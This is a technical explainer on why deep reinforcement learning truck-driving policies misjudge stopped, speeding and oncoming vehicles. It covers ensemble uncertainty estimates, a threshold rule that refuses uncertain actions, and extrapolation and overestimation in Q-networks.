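# How deep reinforcement learning driving policies fail on stopped, speeding and other unfamiliar vehicles

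## How a driving policy is trained and what lies outside its training

An automated vehicle's *policy* is the rule that takes what the vehicle observes and returns an action, such as accelerating, braking or changing lane. Early teams wrote these rules by hand, case by case. Deep reinforcement learning instead trains a neural network by trial and error, usually in a traffic simulator because errors on a real road can kill people. The resulting policy can drive well in the traffic that the simulator produces. But there is little reason to trust its choice on a real highway when it encounters a car that has broken down in its lane, or one going far faster than any car in the simulator.

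### The learning loop

A simple example comes from *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2020), a study from Chalmers University of Technology and the truck maker Volvo. The *ego vehicle*, the one the policy controls, was a 16-metre truck and trailer on a simulated one-way, three-lane highway with 25 passenger cars. Once per simulated second, the policy received the *state*, which was the position and speed of the truck and of every vehicle within 200 metres, and chose one of ten *actions*. Nine actions combined a speed choice (accelerate or brake mildly, at 1 m/s², or do neither) with a lane choice (stay, left or right), and the tenth was hard braking at 4 m/s². The simulator then simulated the next second of traffic and returned a new state and a number called the *reward*.

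Designers use the reward to specify the behavior they want. The truck earned up to 1 point per second, with the full point at its top speed of 25 m/s. It lost 10 points for a collision or for leaving the road, and either one ended the run. It also lost 10 points for driving too close to another vehicle or forcing one into emergency braking, but the run continued. It lost 1 point for every lane change, to discourage weaving.

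A policy that maximised only the next reward would hardly ever brake. The method therefore maximises the *discounted return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k}$$

Here $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ seconds from now, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, was 0.99. Driving at top speed forever is then worth 100 points, while ten seconds at top speed followed by a crash in the eleventh is worth about 1.4. Most of the difference is the reward the car would have earned had it kept driving, rather than the 10-point crash penalty.

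The *Q-value* of an action, written $Q(s,a)$, is the discounted return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing as well as possible from then on. If somebody handed over the correct Q-values, driving would be easy: compute ten numbers, take the action with the highest. A Deep Q-Network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates these numbers. During training the computer stores each experience as a state $s$, the action $a$, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. It repeatedly draws a small random batch $M$ from that memory and adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

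$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_M\Big[\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\big)^2\Big]$$

The last term is the network's current estimate. The first two add up to the target, a slightly better-informed estimate that combines the reward received with the discounted value of the best next action $a'$. Here $\theta^-$ is an older copy of the weights, which training refreshes only occasionally so that the target does not shift at every step, and $\mathbb{E}_M$ is the average over the batch. Suppose the network's estimate for "stay in lane" is 80, the truck earns 1 point, and the best action in the next state has a value of 82. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 82 = 82.2, so the update raises the estimate slightly above 80. Hoel and colleagues used a common variant, Double DQN, which changes only how the formula picks the next action.

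Every term in the loss comes from a stored experience, so the formula sets no target for states that were never stored.

### How the simulator decides what training contains

The *training distribution* is the set of situations the policy met in training and how often it met each one. The simulator's settings determine it indirectly, and so in part does the policy itself, since a truck that has learned to keep its distance has few near misses. A situation is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when it never or almost never occurred in training.

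The decisive setting in the highway study gave each car a random desired speed between 15 and 35 m/s (54 to 126 km/h). The cars ran in SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility), a widely used traffic simulator. According to the *VehicleSpeed* page of SUMO's manual, a car with a free road accelerates to its desired speed and slows for traffic ahead, junctions, a lane that does not lead to its destination, or a user-defined stop. Simulated cars do not break down on an open highway by themselves, so someone has to put a stationary car there.

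With SUMO's default settings, a policy rarely meets very fast cars in training. SUMO's *Definition of Vehicles, Vehicle Types, and Routes* explains that the simulator sets each passenger car's preferred speed by multiplying the speed limit by a random factor. The factor follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, cut off at 0.2 and 2, so about 95% of preferred speeds fall between 80% and 120% of the limit. Hoel and colleagues trained for five million steps, or roughly 50,000 episodes with 25 cars each. In a run of that size with a 30 m/s limit, about 40 of the 1.25 million cars would have a preferred speed above 42 m/s, and on average fewer than one would have a preferred speed above 45 m/s. The settings permit a preferred speed of 55 m/s, but the odds of a car having one that high are below one in a thousand million million. The range of traffic the simulator can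 produce is therefore a poor guide to what a policy has practised.

### Never, rarely, or only in another combination

The stationary car is an example of the first and simplest case, a value that training never generated. An oncoming car is another example for a policy that has only driven on one-way roads. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calls this extrapolation and says that standard methods give no reason to expect correct behaviour at values entirely outside the training range. Correct behaviour there requires something extra, such as built-in prior knowledge or adaptation after deployment.

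*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) gives a reason to doubt that a handful of examples would fix the problem. Training adjusts the weights along a gradient, a direction of improvement estimated by averaging over samples. If the contributions of ordinary driving cancel out on average and critical events carry all the useful signal, the overall average is still correct in the long run. But its variance is at least $1/\rho$ times that of an estimate from the critical samples alone, where $\rho$ is the share of critical samples. If one sample in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times larger, and noise from ordinary driving obscures the signal from a few critical examples.

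The theorem assumes that ordinary samples change the weights about as much as critical ones do, which Liu and Feng consider realistic especially early in training. Even without that assumption, critical samples would be scarce, since a ten-second encounter with a speeding car fills only ten of the 500,000 places in the highway policy's memory. Liu and Feng also point out that training needs near misses as well as crashes, because the gradient depends on both.

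The remaining case is harder to spot because each measured value is familiar and only the combination is new. The highway network, for example, receives the truck's own speed and the other car's speed relative to the truck. When the truck approaches a stopped car at 25 m/s, the relative speed is −25 m/s. In training, a car cruising at the lowest desired speed of 15 m/s gave −10 m/s at worst, so −25 m/s is itself unfamiliar. If the truck then brakes to 10 m/s, the relative speed becomes −10 m/s, which is common in training, and the truck has presumably driven at 10 m/s at some point in training too. Only the combination of the two values shows that the car ahead is standing still. A routine that compared each input with its own training range would not detect the problem.

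Kirk and colleagues call this combinatorial interpolation. In their example, a simulator varies either friction or gravity during training while holding the other fixed, and the test lowers both. They consider combinatorial interpolation easier than extrapolation along a numerical scale. They also warn that a policy which has never experienced two factors varying together cannot learn that the factors vary independently, which makes every kind of generalisation harder.

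### Unusual states and unusual dynamics

A stopped car is unusual on a highway, but its behavior is predictable because it stays at rest. A car that crosses from the left lane to the right lane within one second is unusual in how it moves. No car did this in training, because a single lane change took four seconds in the highway simulation. Snapshots from before and after the swerve both look like normal traffic, and only the change between them is new. The highway policy received only the latest snapshot, so its input contained nothing unusual.

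Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, distinguish two kinds of out-of-distribution execution. In the state-based kind, the policy reaches a state that training covered too thinly. In the environment-based kind, the states look the same as before, but the rules by which one leads to the next have changed. They argue that detectors which measure a policy's uncertainty miss changed dynamics, while detectors which check whether events unfold as they did in training have tended to miss unfamiliar states. A speeding car is a mixed case, because its speed is an unfamiliar value in the state and it also covers more ground each second than any car did in training.

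Researchers define "out-of-distribution" differently. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, use "out-of-distribution dynamics" only for changes in how a process evolves. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, separate *semantic* anomalies, which change the dynamics, from *sensory* ones, such as a smudge on a camera lens, which change only what the policy receives. Prashant and colleagues even count familiar but highly random states as out-of-distribution, a broader definition than most discussions of a broken-down car would need.

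### Two kinds of uncertainty

The policy's output doesn't show whether a situation resembles its training. The network turns any input into ten Q-values, which estimate the future reward of each action, and the vehicle carries out the action with the highest value. Hoel and colleagues call this a fundamental problem with earlier driving policies: a policy trained on a one-way highway still returns a decision when placed in oncoming traffic, with no sign of whether it has met anything similar. A high Q-value isn't reassuring either, because in an unfamiliar state it may be high because the estimate is wrong.

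The driving policy lacks a measure of uncertainty, which can be of two kinds. The first, *aleatoric* uncertainty, is due to chance, so more training does not reduce it. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021) illustrate it in *Ensemble Quantile Networks* with a junction where buildings or other obstacles hide the crossing traffic. From the truck's position, whether a car is about to emerge is a matter of chance.

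Their simulation of such a junction in sparse traffic shows how a fully trained policy can crash without any gap in its training. A policy that maximised the average return drove through at full speed whenever it detected no crossing car, and collided in 10.8% of test runs. The crossing cars did not brake for the truck, which inflates the figure. The policy's network estimated the whole spread of possible returns, including the small chance of a crash, but driving through at full speed still gave the highest average return. The researchers trained a second policy to maximise the average of the worse half of outcomes, and it slowed down at the blind spot. Collisions fell to 0.1%, while the mean crossing time rose from 15.8 to 24.0 seconds.

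*Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of experience, and more data would reduce it. The same paper gives the example of a policy that has practised only normal driving and then faces a speeding driver or an accident. The policy has no experience from which to estimate what would happen if it changed lanes in front of the speeding car, even if nothing about that car is random. Rare situations probably cause epistemic uncertainty too. Hoel's doctoral thesis, *Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving using Reinforcement Learning* (2021), suggests that some collisions in otherwise familiar traffic stem from situations so infrequent in training that the uncertainty about them stays high.

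### Disagreement as a measure of inexperience

One network gives one Q-value per action, which leaves nothing to compare. An *ensemble* is a set of networks that learn the same task from different starting weights and different samples of the experience. Where there was plenty of data, training pulls their estimates together. Where there was none, nothing does, and Hoel and colleagues strengthened the effect by adding a fixed random network to each member. The *coefficient of variation* puts a number on the disagreement:

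$$c_v(s,a) = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the ensemble's Q-values}}{\text{mean of the ensemble's Q-values}}$$

For example, five networks evaluating "stay in lane" in ordinary traffic might return 99, 100, 100, 100 and 101. The mean is 100, the standard deviation is 0.63, and the coefficient of variation, $c_v$, is about 0.006. In an unfamiliar situation, the same networks might return 60, 80, 95, 110 and 130. The mean is still close, at 95, but the standard deviation is 24 and $c_v$ is 0.25. A policy that used only the mean would treat the two situations almost alike.

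This measures only epistemic uncertainty. At the hidden junction, all the networks may agree closely on the average return of driving through, even though a crash is still possible. Dividing by the mean also makes the ratio very large when the mean is close to zero, even if the networks nearly agree. In the junction study, where a successful crossing earned 10 points and a collision lost 10, Hoel and colleagues used the variance of the Q-values instead.

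On the highway, with ten networks and about four million training steps, the ratio $c_v$ for the chosen action settled near 0.01 in familiar traffic. Hoel and colleagues set the limit for an acceptable action at 0.02. In various situations with an oncoming vehicle, $c_v$ was consistently above 0.2.

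## Highway tests with a stopped vehicle and a speeding vehicle

Hoel and colleagues made the truck refuse any action whose coefficient of variation ($c_v$) was above 0.02, since a high $c_v$ shows that the networks disagree. They then tested it in two highway scenes that never occurred in training. In one, a car stood still in the truck's lane. In the other, a car came up from behind at 55 m/s (198 km/h). A standard DQN policy crashed in both scenes, while the ensemble policy avoided both crashes, although its Q-values favoured much the same mistakes.

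### The traffic and the drivers

The training traffic was more demanding than average highway traffic. At the start of each run, Hoel and colleagues put slower cars ahead of the truck and faster ones behind it, so that it soon had to decide whether to overtake. Cars could pass on either side. The researchers set driver cooperation to zero in SUMO's lane-change model. The truck could not abort a lane change. A run lasted 100 seconds unless the truck crashed or left the road first.

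The speed reward was proportional to the truck's speed, so a truck moving at 5 m/s earned 0.2 points per second and a stationary truck earned nothing. The 10-point penalty for driving too close applied whenever the gap to another vehicle fell below 2.5 seconds, or about 62 metres at top speed. The penalty for forcing another vehicle into emergency braking applied when that vehicle decelerated at more than 4.5 m/s².

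Besides positions and speeds, each network's input included which vehicles were changing lanes. The network processed every car with the same weights and then kept only the largest value of each resulting feature, so the order of the cars made no difference. The researchers divided relative speeds by 20 m/s, the difference between the fastest and slowest desired speeds, to keep the inputs between −1 and 1. But for a truck at top speed, a stationary car gives −1.25 and a car at 55 m/s gives 1.5.

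Other researchers trained trucks in very similar traffic in *Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which used the same simulator, top speed, range of car speeds and sensor range, but 15 cars instead of 25.

Hoel and colleagues compared three drivers: SUMO's own driver model, which combines an adaptive cruise controller with hand-written overtaking rules; a Double DQN policy with a single network; and an ensemble policy with ten networks. Both learned policies trained for five million steps with the same learning rate and memory size, but they differed in how they tried out new actions. The DQN policy began by acting at random and reduced the share of random actions to 5% over the first million steps. With the ensemble policy, one randomly picked member of the ensemble drove each training run. On a desktop computer, the DQN policy took 36 hours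 to train. The ensemble took only 72 hours, despite having ten times as many networks, because they can train in parallel.

### Performance in ordinary traffic

After every 50,000 training steps, the researchers tested both policies on the same 100 runs, which they generated in the same way as the training traffic but kept out of training. They repeated the training with ten random seeds, each giving different starting weights and traffic.

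Both policies quickly learned to brake, which let them complete all the test runs without a collision. With more training they also learned to overtake slow vehicles, and from then on they earned a higher return than SUMO's driver model. The DQN policy was less steady and occasionally collided later in training. The ensemble policy earned a slightly higher return, which varied little between seeds. Hoel and colleagues think this is probably because it had come close to the best possible policy.

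A hundred runs amount to less than three hours of driving. A policy that completes all of them without a collision could still have a true collision rate of up to about 3% per run, at 95% confidence. The tests are therefore far too small to show that either policy is safe. They do show that both policies had learned the task, so it is hard to attribute the later crashes to generally poor driving.

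### The rule for refusing an action

In the unfamiliar scenes, the ensemble policy chose its actions by the following rule:

$$\pi(s) = \begin{cases} \displaystyle\arg\max_{a\,:\;c_v(s,a)\,<\,c_v^{\text{safe}}} \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Q_k(s,a) & \text{if at least one action is below the limit} \\[2ex] a_{\text{safe}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $K = 10$ is the number of networks, and $Q_k(s,a)$ is the Q-value from network $k$. The *uncertainty threshold* $c_v^{\text{safe}}$ was 0.02. The *fallback action* $a_{\text{safe}}$ was to stay in lane and brake at 4 m/s². The policy takes the action with the highest mean Q-value among those whose $c_v$ is below the threshold.

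Suppose changing left has a mean Q-value of 90 and a $c_v$ of 0.03, while braking mildly has a mean of 86 and a $c_v$ of 0.01. The policy brakes mildly, even though changing left has the higher estimate, because the $c_v$ for changing left is above the limit of 0.02. If every action had a $c_v$ of 0.03, the truck would brake hard. The limit is strict, since for an action with a mean Q-value of 90 it allows a standard deviation of at most 1.8 among the ten networks' estimates.

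The printed formula doesn't properly handle actions with a negative mean Q-value. A truck that drives off the road at top speed gets a reward of about −9 and the run ends, so the mean Q-value of that action should be negative. Dividing by that mean gives a negative $c_v$, which is below any positive limit. Taken literally, the rule could allow driving off the road whenever it ruled out every other action. The truck did not do this in the tests, and Hoel and colleagues report very high uncertainty for lane changes beside the stopped car, so their program presumably ignores the sign.

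They chose the limit of 0.02 using only ordinary traffic. During the test runs they recorded $c_v$ for each action the policy took, and they set the limit at twice the level where the values settled. The method needs no examples of the hazards it is meant to catch, which is an advantage because nobody can list them all in advance. But it covers only the actions that the policy chose, and $c_v$ for the others could be higher. If the policy's first choice exceeds the limit, its second choice may therefore exceed it too, even in traffic that is not very unusual.

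The limit does not carry over to other policies. In *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020) used the same rule with a limit of 0.2, because $c_v$ in ordinary intersection traffic averaged about 0.04 and exceeded 0.15 in 1% of decisions. They left a more systematic way of choosing the limit to future work.

A fixed limit also treats a value of 0.021 the same as one of 0.2. For vehicles with a more advanced safety system, Hoel and colleagues suggest passing on a continuous confidence score instead:

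$$\text{confidence} = 1 - \frac{c_v(s,a) - c_v^{\text{min}}}{c_v^{\text{safe}} - c_v^{\text{min}}}$$

The parameter $c_v^{\text{min}}$ is the level of uncertainty that counts as full confidence. If it is 0.01, an action with a $c_v$ of 0.015 scores 0.5, and one with a $c_v$ of 0.025 scores −0.5. An action with a score below zero is considered unsafe. This version was not tested.

### A stopped car in the truck's lane

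The first scene represents the aftermath of an accident. The truck starts in the rightmost lane at 25 m/s, with a stationary car 300 metres ahead in the same lane. Several slower vehicles occupy the centre lane, so the truck cannot change lanes and has to stop.

The truck travels at 25 metres per second. For the first four seconds, the stationary car is out of sensor range, so neither policy has any information about it. The car appears in the input at four seconds, when it is 200 metres away. A truck that never braked would reach it eight seconds later.

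The DQN policy responds to the car by braking as the truck approaches, but it starts too late and the truck hits the car.

The ensemble policy's Q-values were no better. While the car was still far away, keeping the current speed had the highest mean Q-value, and Hoel and colleagues state that the truck would have collided if it had followed that estimate. But $c_v$ rose above 0.02 as soon as the car came within sensor range. They plotted it for the four actions that stay in lane (accelerating, holding speed, braking mildly and braking hard), and it was orders of magnitude larger for the lane changes. The truck therefore used the fallback action and stopped in time. It had plenty of room, since braking at 4 m/s² from top speed takes about 78 metres.

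Ten networks were no better than one at estimating the value of continuing to drive. The truck avoided a crash because the networks' estimates differed and the designers had decided that it should brake when its estimates were unreliable.

The rule also checks all ten actions again every second, so the truck keeps braking only while the estimates remain uncertain. As the truck slows down, the relative speed of the stationary car returns to values that were common in training. If $c_v$ had fallen below the limit too early, the truck would have gone back to the permitted action with the highest Q-value, possibly the one that led to the crash. The truck did stop in this scene, but the rule does not guarantee that a truck will finish every emergency stop it begins.

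### A car at 55 m/s in the next lane

In the second scene, the truck is behind a slow vehicle and has good reason to overtake it on the left. A car is approaching from behind in the lane to the truck's left at 55 m/s, 20 m/s above the highest desired speed of any car in training.

The DQN policy changes lanes, and the speeding car cannot brake fast enough to avoid hitting the truck. The car gains on the truck at 30 m/s or more, so it covers the 200 metres from the edge of the sensor range in less than seven seconds. A lane change takes four seconds. In training, a car at 35 m/s would have needed 20 seconds to catch a truck at top speed from the same distance.

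The ensemble policy again gives its highest Q-values to the dangerous actions, in this case the lane changes. But their $c_v$ stays above the limit of 0.025 until the speeding car has passed, so the policy does not select them. Instead, the truck stays in its lane and brakes at 1 m/s², which has a $c_v$ of about 0.015. Once the car has passed, $c_v$ for changing lanes falls below the limit, and the truck moves over to overtake.

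The truck never needed the fallback action here. The rule could reject the lane change and still accept an ordinary, mild manoeuvre because it checks each action separately. A system that raised one alarm for the whole situation and always responded by braking hard would have slowed the truck sharply for a car that was going to pass it in another lane.

The margin was narrow, though. A limit of 0.03 might have allowed the lane change, and a limit of 0.01 would have ruled out the mild braking too. For an action worth 80 points, a $c_v$ of 0.015 is a standard deviation of 1.2 points and a $c_v$ of 0.025 is one of 2 points, so the networks' disagreement over the safe manoeuvre and over the one that led to a crash differed by less than a point. Hoel and colleagues did not report how the outcome changed with other limits, or whether ten networks trained from another seed would have produced the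 same result.

### Oncoming traffic

Oncoming vehicles gave the clearest signal, with $c_v$ at least ten times the limit. Hoel and colleagues report only the uncertainty for these cases, not how the truck fared. They consider a stopped vehicle a more representative hazard for a policy that drives on one-way highways.

| Situation | Coefficient of variation | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic, chosen action | About 0.01 | Accepted |
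| Speeding car, mild braking in lane | About 0.015 | Accepted |
| Speeding car, changing lanes | Above 0.025 until the car has passed | Refused |
| Stopped car within sensor range | Above 0.02 | Hard braking |
| Oncoming vehicle | Above 0.2 | Over the limit; outcome not reported |

$c_v$ does not reliably indicate how dangerous a situation is. Pulling out in front of the speeding car had a $c_v$ only slightly over the limit, yet it caused a collision. An oncoming vehicle on the far side of the road might produce a much higher value without ever coming near the truck. A hazard that looks fairly similar to ordinary traffic can have a $c_v$ just under the limit.

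### Collision rates, false alarms and the fallback action

Hoel and colleagues describe one outcome per policy for each of the two scenes. They trained ten versions of each policy but do not report how many would have crashed. They also do not report results for a closer stopped car, a slower truck or a speeding car that was only slightly too fast. They published their code and videos of these and some other scenes. One example is enough to show that a policy with a good record in ordinary traffic can fail in this way, but not to estimate how often it fails or how often the rule prevents a crash. Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg did count collisions in their intersection study, over a range of vehicle speeds.

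Researchers still use single scenes as demonstrations. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) presents a case study in which three crashed vehicles block the path of a car turning left at an intersection, and describes such scenes as rare in real traffic and in training data.

*Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) sorted 113,000 simulated drives into ten equal groups by the policy's epistemic uncertainty, measured by running a network repeatedly with random parts switched off. In the least uncertain group, 1.01% of drives ended in a collision, off the road or short of the goal, compared with 14.96% in the most uncertain group. This is far stronger evidence that uncertainty and failure go together than two scenes can provide, but it concerns a different policy and a different measure, and it does not single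 out stopped or speeding vehicles.

False alarms matter because about 85% of the drives succeeded even in the most uncertain group. A vehicle that stopped using its learned policy in every drive in that group would interrupt more than five successful drives for every failure it might prevent.

The highway study does not measure how often the limit causes needless braking. The limit was switched off during the ordinary test runs because $c_v$ changes as training proceeds, so the good results in familiar traffic do not include any needless braking it might cause. The study also reports no unfamiliar but harmless scene, such as a broken-down car two lanes away with a clear road ahead of the truck. The networks had never encountered a stationary car in any lane, so $c_v$ might well exceed the limit there too. At one decision per second, even a refusal rate of 1% would mean about one refusal in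 every 100-second run.

*Centaur* (2025) measured how much such caution can worsen driving, using a planner not trained by reinforcement learning. Switching to a conservative preset path whenever uncertainty was high clearly lowered the overall driving score, whichever uncertainty measure triggered the switch. The measure that best identified failures triggered the switch most often and led to a lower driving score than a less sensitive measure did, so better failure detection can make driving worse if the only response is a crude one.

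The highway rule also relies on hard braking being safe. It was safe in the test with the stopped car, where the truck had a clear lane and 200 metres to spare. It is less clearly safe when a car is close behind the truck, and a truck that stops on a highway becomes an obstacle for other vehicles. In his thesis, Hoel says a real vehicle would need a more advanced backup policy. He also assumes throughout that a separate safety layer monitors the learned policy's decisions.

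Hoel and colleagues included SUMO's driver model, with its adaptive cruise controller, in the ordinary test runs but report no result for it in either of the unfamiliar scenes, although that comparison would have been easy to make. A conventional controller that keeps a safe distance might have stopped for the stationary car without any estimate of uncertainty. The study shows that the rule protects a truck from its own learned policy in these two scenes, but not whether simpler protection would have worked as well.

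## Why the policy misjudges vehicles it has not met

In the highway scenes, ten networks made much the same mistakes as one, so an unlucky training run doesn't explain them well. Better explanations are how a network produces Q-values for traffic it has no data on and how quickly the necessary distances grow with the difference in speed.

### Q-values without data

The training loss covers only stored experiences, so a wrong Q-value does not increase the loss if the memory contains no similar state. For example, a truck may be travelling at 25 m/s, 100 metres behind a stationary car, with slower traffic blocking the next lane. If the truck holds its speed for one more second, it can no longer stop in time, so the correct Q-value of holding speed is negative. If no similar state is stored, a network that estimates this value at 90 would have the same training loss as one that estimates it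 correctly.

Training still affects the Q-values for such states, because the network uses the same weights for every state. An update for one state also changes the estimates for others, especially those it processes in a similar way. In the highway training, the closest thing to a stationary car was a slow one, and a car driving at 15 m/s, 200 metres ahead, requires no response for more than ten seconds.

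*State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (Duan, He and colleagues, 2025) reports Q-values carrying over like this at a simulated roundabout. The four other vehicles were either all cars or all bicycles in training, but a mixture in the test. A policy trained with Conservative Q-Learning, a method that learns from a fixed set of recordings, gave the mixed traffic about the same Q-values as familiar traffic, both in runs that went well and in runs that failed. Duan and colleagues take this as a sign of memorisation.

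### Straight lines beyond the data

The highway network consists mostly of *rectified linear units* (ReLUs), which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. A network of such units computes a function made of flat pieces joined at edges. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained ReLU networks on various curves and found that their predictions straightened out almost immediately outside the training range. A straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in those predictions.

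They also proved a version of this for an idealised network with two layers, unlimited width and very small training steps. If $f$ is the trained network and $v$ any direction leading away from the origin of the input space, then for every $h > 0$

$$f\big((t+h)\,v\big) - f(t\,v) \;\to\; \beta_v \, h \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

The slope $\beta_v$ is a constant that depends on the training data and the direction. The gap between the actual slope and $\beta_v$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/t$. In experiments, networks of other depths and widths behaved the same way. They extrapolated linear functions well but got quadratic functions, cosines and square roots wrong.

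This matters because braking distance is quadratic. A truck that closes on the car ahead with a speed difference $\Delta v$ and brakes at a rate $a$ uses up a gap of

$$d = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2a}$$

before the two speeds match. The network does not output this distance, but its Q-values have to reflect it if the truck is to brake in time. Suppose they reflected it perfectly for hard braking at closing speeds up to 10 m/s, the most that a cruising car ahead produced in training, and then continued in a straight line. At 25 m/s the line gives 50 metres, while the truck needs 78. A truck that started braking hard at 50 metres would hit the stationary car at 15 m/s, or 54 km/h.

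This calculation and the other braking and lane-change figures below are simple kinematics based on the study's settings, not results that Hoel and colleagues reported. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover their network, which has more layers and a different structure.

Neural networks sometimes extrapolate towards a constant instead of in a straight line. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as high-dimensional inputs (images and text) became less familiar, predictions often drifted towards a value close to the best guess the network could make without any input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's built-in constants dominated the output. The pattern held across eight datasets, though not for inputs designed to fool the network.

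The highway network receives about a hundred numbers, far fewer than an image contains, so it is unclear which pattern would dominate. A drift towards the average would not help the truck, because the average Q-value of each action reflects ordinary traffic, where holding speed is presumably better than braking hard.

Kang and colleagues show that a designer can make the default cautious. In one of their tasks, a correct classification earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4 and abstaining earned 0. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess would lose 3.5 points on average, so a network that fell back on averages would abstain. The highway reward contains nothing comparable, because a truck that slows down for no reason earns less.

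### Stopping for a stationary car

The table compares the most demanding ordinary encounters with the two highway scenes, for a truck at its top speed of 25 m/s. It lists the truck's braking when the car is ahead, and the car's braking when the car is behind.

| | Car ahead at 15 m/s | Stationary car ahead | Car behind at 35 m/s | Car behind at 55 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing speed | 10 m/s | 25 m/s | 10 m/s | 30 m/s |
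| Gap used up by braking at 1 m/s² | 50 m | 312.5 m | – | – |
| Gap used up by braking at 4 m/s² | 12.5 m | 78 m | – | – |
| Gap used up during a 4-second lane change | – | – | 40 m | 120 m |
| Gap used up by braking at 4.5 m/s² | – | – | 11 m | 100 m |
| Relative speed as the network receives it | −0.5 | −1.25 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Behind a car moving at 15 m/s, the truck can brake mildly, at 1 m/s². It must start braking about 91 metres away to avoid the penalty for following within 2.5 seconds. If it braked the same way from that distance behind a stationary car, it would crash at about 21 m/s. Switching to hard braking after one second would be too late, because the truck would be doing 24 m/s with 66 metres left and would need 72 metres to stop.

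Mild braking could not have prevented this crash. A truck braking mildly from 25 m/s needs 312.5 metres to stop, and its sensors reach only 200 metres. If the truck had braked mildly from the moment the car came into view, it would still have hit the car at 15 m/s.

If the truck brakes hard, it can wait up to 4.9 seconds after first sight and still avoid a crash. Since the policy makes one decision per second, the decision at four seconds is the last one that can prevent the crash. At five seconds the truck is 75 metres away, and hard braking only reduces the impact speed to 5 m/s.

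A small error can therefore make a policy crash, such as treating the stationary car as a slow one for a few seconds too long, or braking only mildly, which had been enough behind slow cars. This is consistent with the DQN truck's late braking, although other errors in the Q-values could have caused the same crash.

### Pulling out in front of a speeding car

During a four-second lane change, a car closing at 10 m/s gains 40 metres on the truck, and a car closing at 30 m/s gains 120. The car then has to slow to the truck's speed, which at 4.5 m/s², just short of emergency braking, uses up another 11 metres of the gap in the first case and 100 in the second.

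The distance the truck needs depends on when the other driver reacts. If the driver starts braking as soon as the truck begins to move over, 11 metres are enough for the slower car and 100 for the speeding one. If the driver brakes only after the lane change, the truck needs 51 metres for the slower car and 220 for the speeding one. The truck's sensors don't reach 220 metres, so a lane that appears clear might not be safe.

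The speeding car's relative speed, 1.5 in the network's input, is three times the highest value that training produced when the truck was at top speed. A car at 35 m/s could produce the same value only if the truck was moving at 5 m/s or less, which must have been rare because the truck earned its reward by driving fast. The replay memory also held only a tenth of the training steps, so it had presumably lost most of the clumsy driving from early in training.

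This combination is hard for the network because the layers that process the surrounding cars receive their relative speeds but not the truck's own speed, which enters only later. Those layers may therefore process the speeding car much like an ordinary fast car approaching a crawling truck. The later layers then have to combine that output with the speed of a truck at its maximum, a pairing that never occurred in training. Xu and colleagues found that missing combinations can make a network extrapolate badly even when the target function is linear. In their experiments, errors were small when the training data covered all directions of the input space and much larger when it covered only some.

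### Why the highest estimate is often too high

A policy that always takes the action with the highest Q-value tends to pick one whose value it overestimates. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, give a formula for a simple case. Suppose all $m$ actions are equally good, and the error of each estimate is random, independent and evenly spread between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$. The highest estimate is then too high by an average of

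$$\epsilon \, \frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

If ten actions are each worth 80 points and each estimate can be off by up to 10 points either way, the highest estimate averages about 88, even though each estimate is right on average.

The errors need not be random. van Hasselt and colleagues prove that if all $m$ actions are equally good and the errors cancel out across them, the highest estimate is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$, where $C$ is the mean squared error. They also fitted polynomials to exact, noise-free values at a few sampled states. The more flexible polynomials passed through every sample but made larger errors between the samples, and the overestimates grew too. Value estimates can therefore fit the training data well and still be too high in other states.

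During training, these overestimates also enter the targets. Double DQN reduces the problem by choosing the best next action with the current weights and valuing it with the older copy. Nagarajan, White and Machado point out in *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) that the two sets of weights remain correlated, so some overestimation persists. Their method trains two separate estimates. It reduced overestimation further and beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games.

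Better targets would still not have given the highway policy experience with a stationary car. During training in familiar traffic, the policy can try an overrated action and crash, and the stored crash then lowers the estimate. On the road, the weights no longer change, so a crash does not correct the estimate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem in offline reinforcement learning, which trains on a fixed dataset. The maximum over estimated action values can select an action that is not in the data, and its inflated value then spreads to the estimates for earlier states.

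*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) measured this effect in recordings of a simulated hopping robot. The recorded actions averaged 62% of the largest possible size, while the actions with the highest learned Q-values averaged 95%. The paper attributes this to straight-line extrapolation, in which an estimate that is still rising where the data ends keeps rising beyond it. This is only indirect evidence about driving, because the robot's states were familiar and only its actions were new, whereas a stationary car makes all ten of the truck's actions unfamiliar at once.

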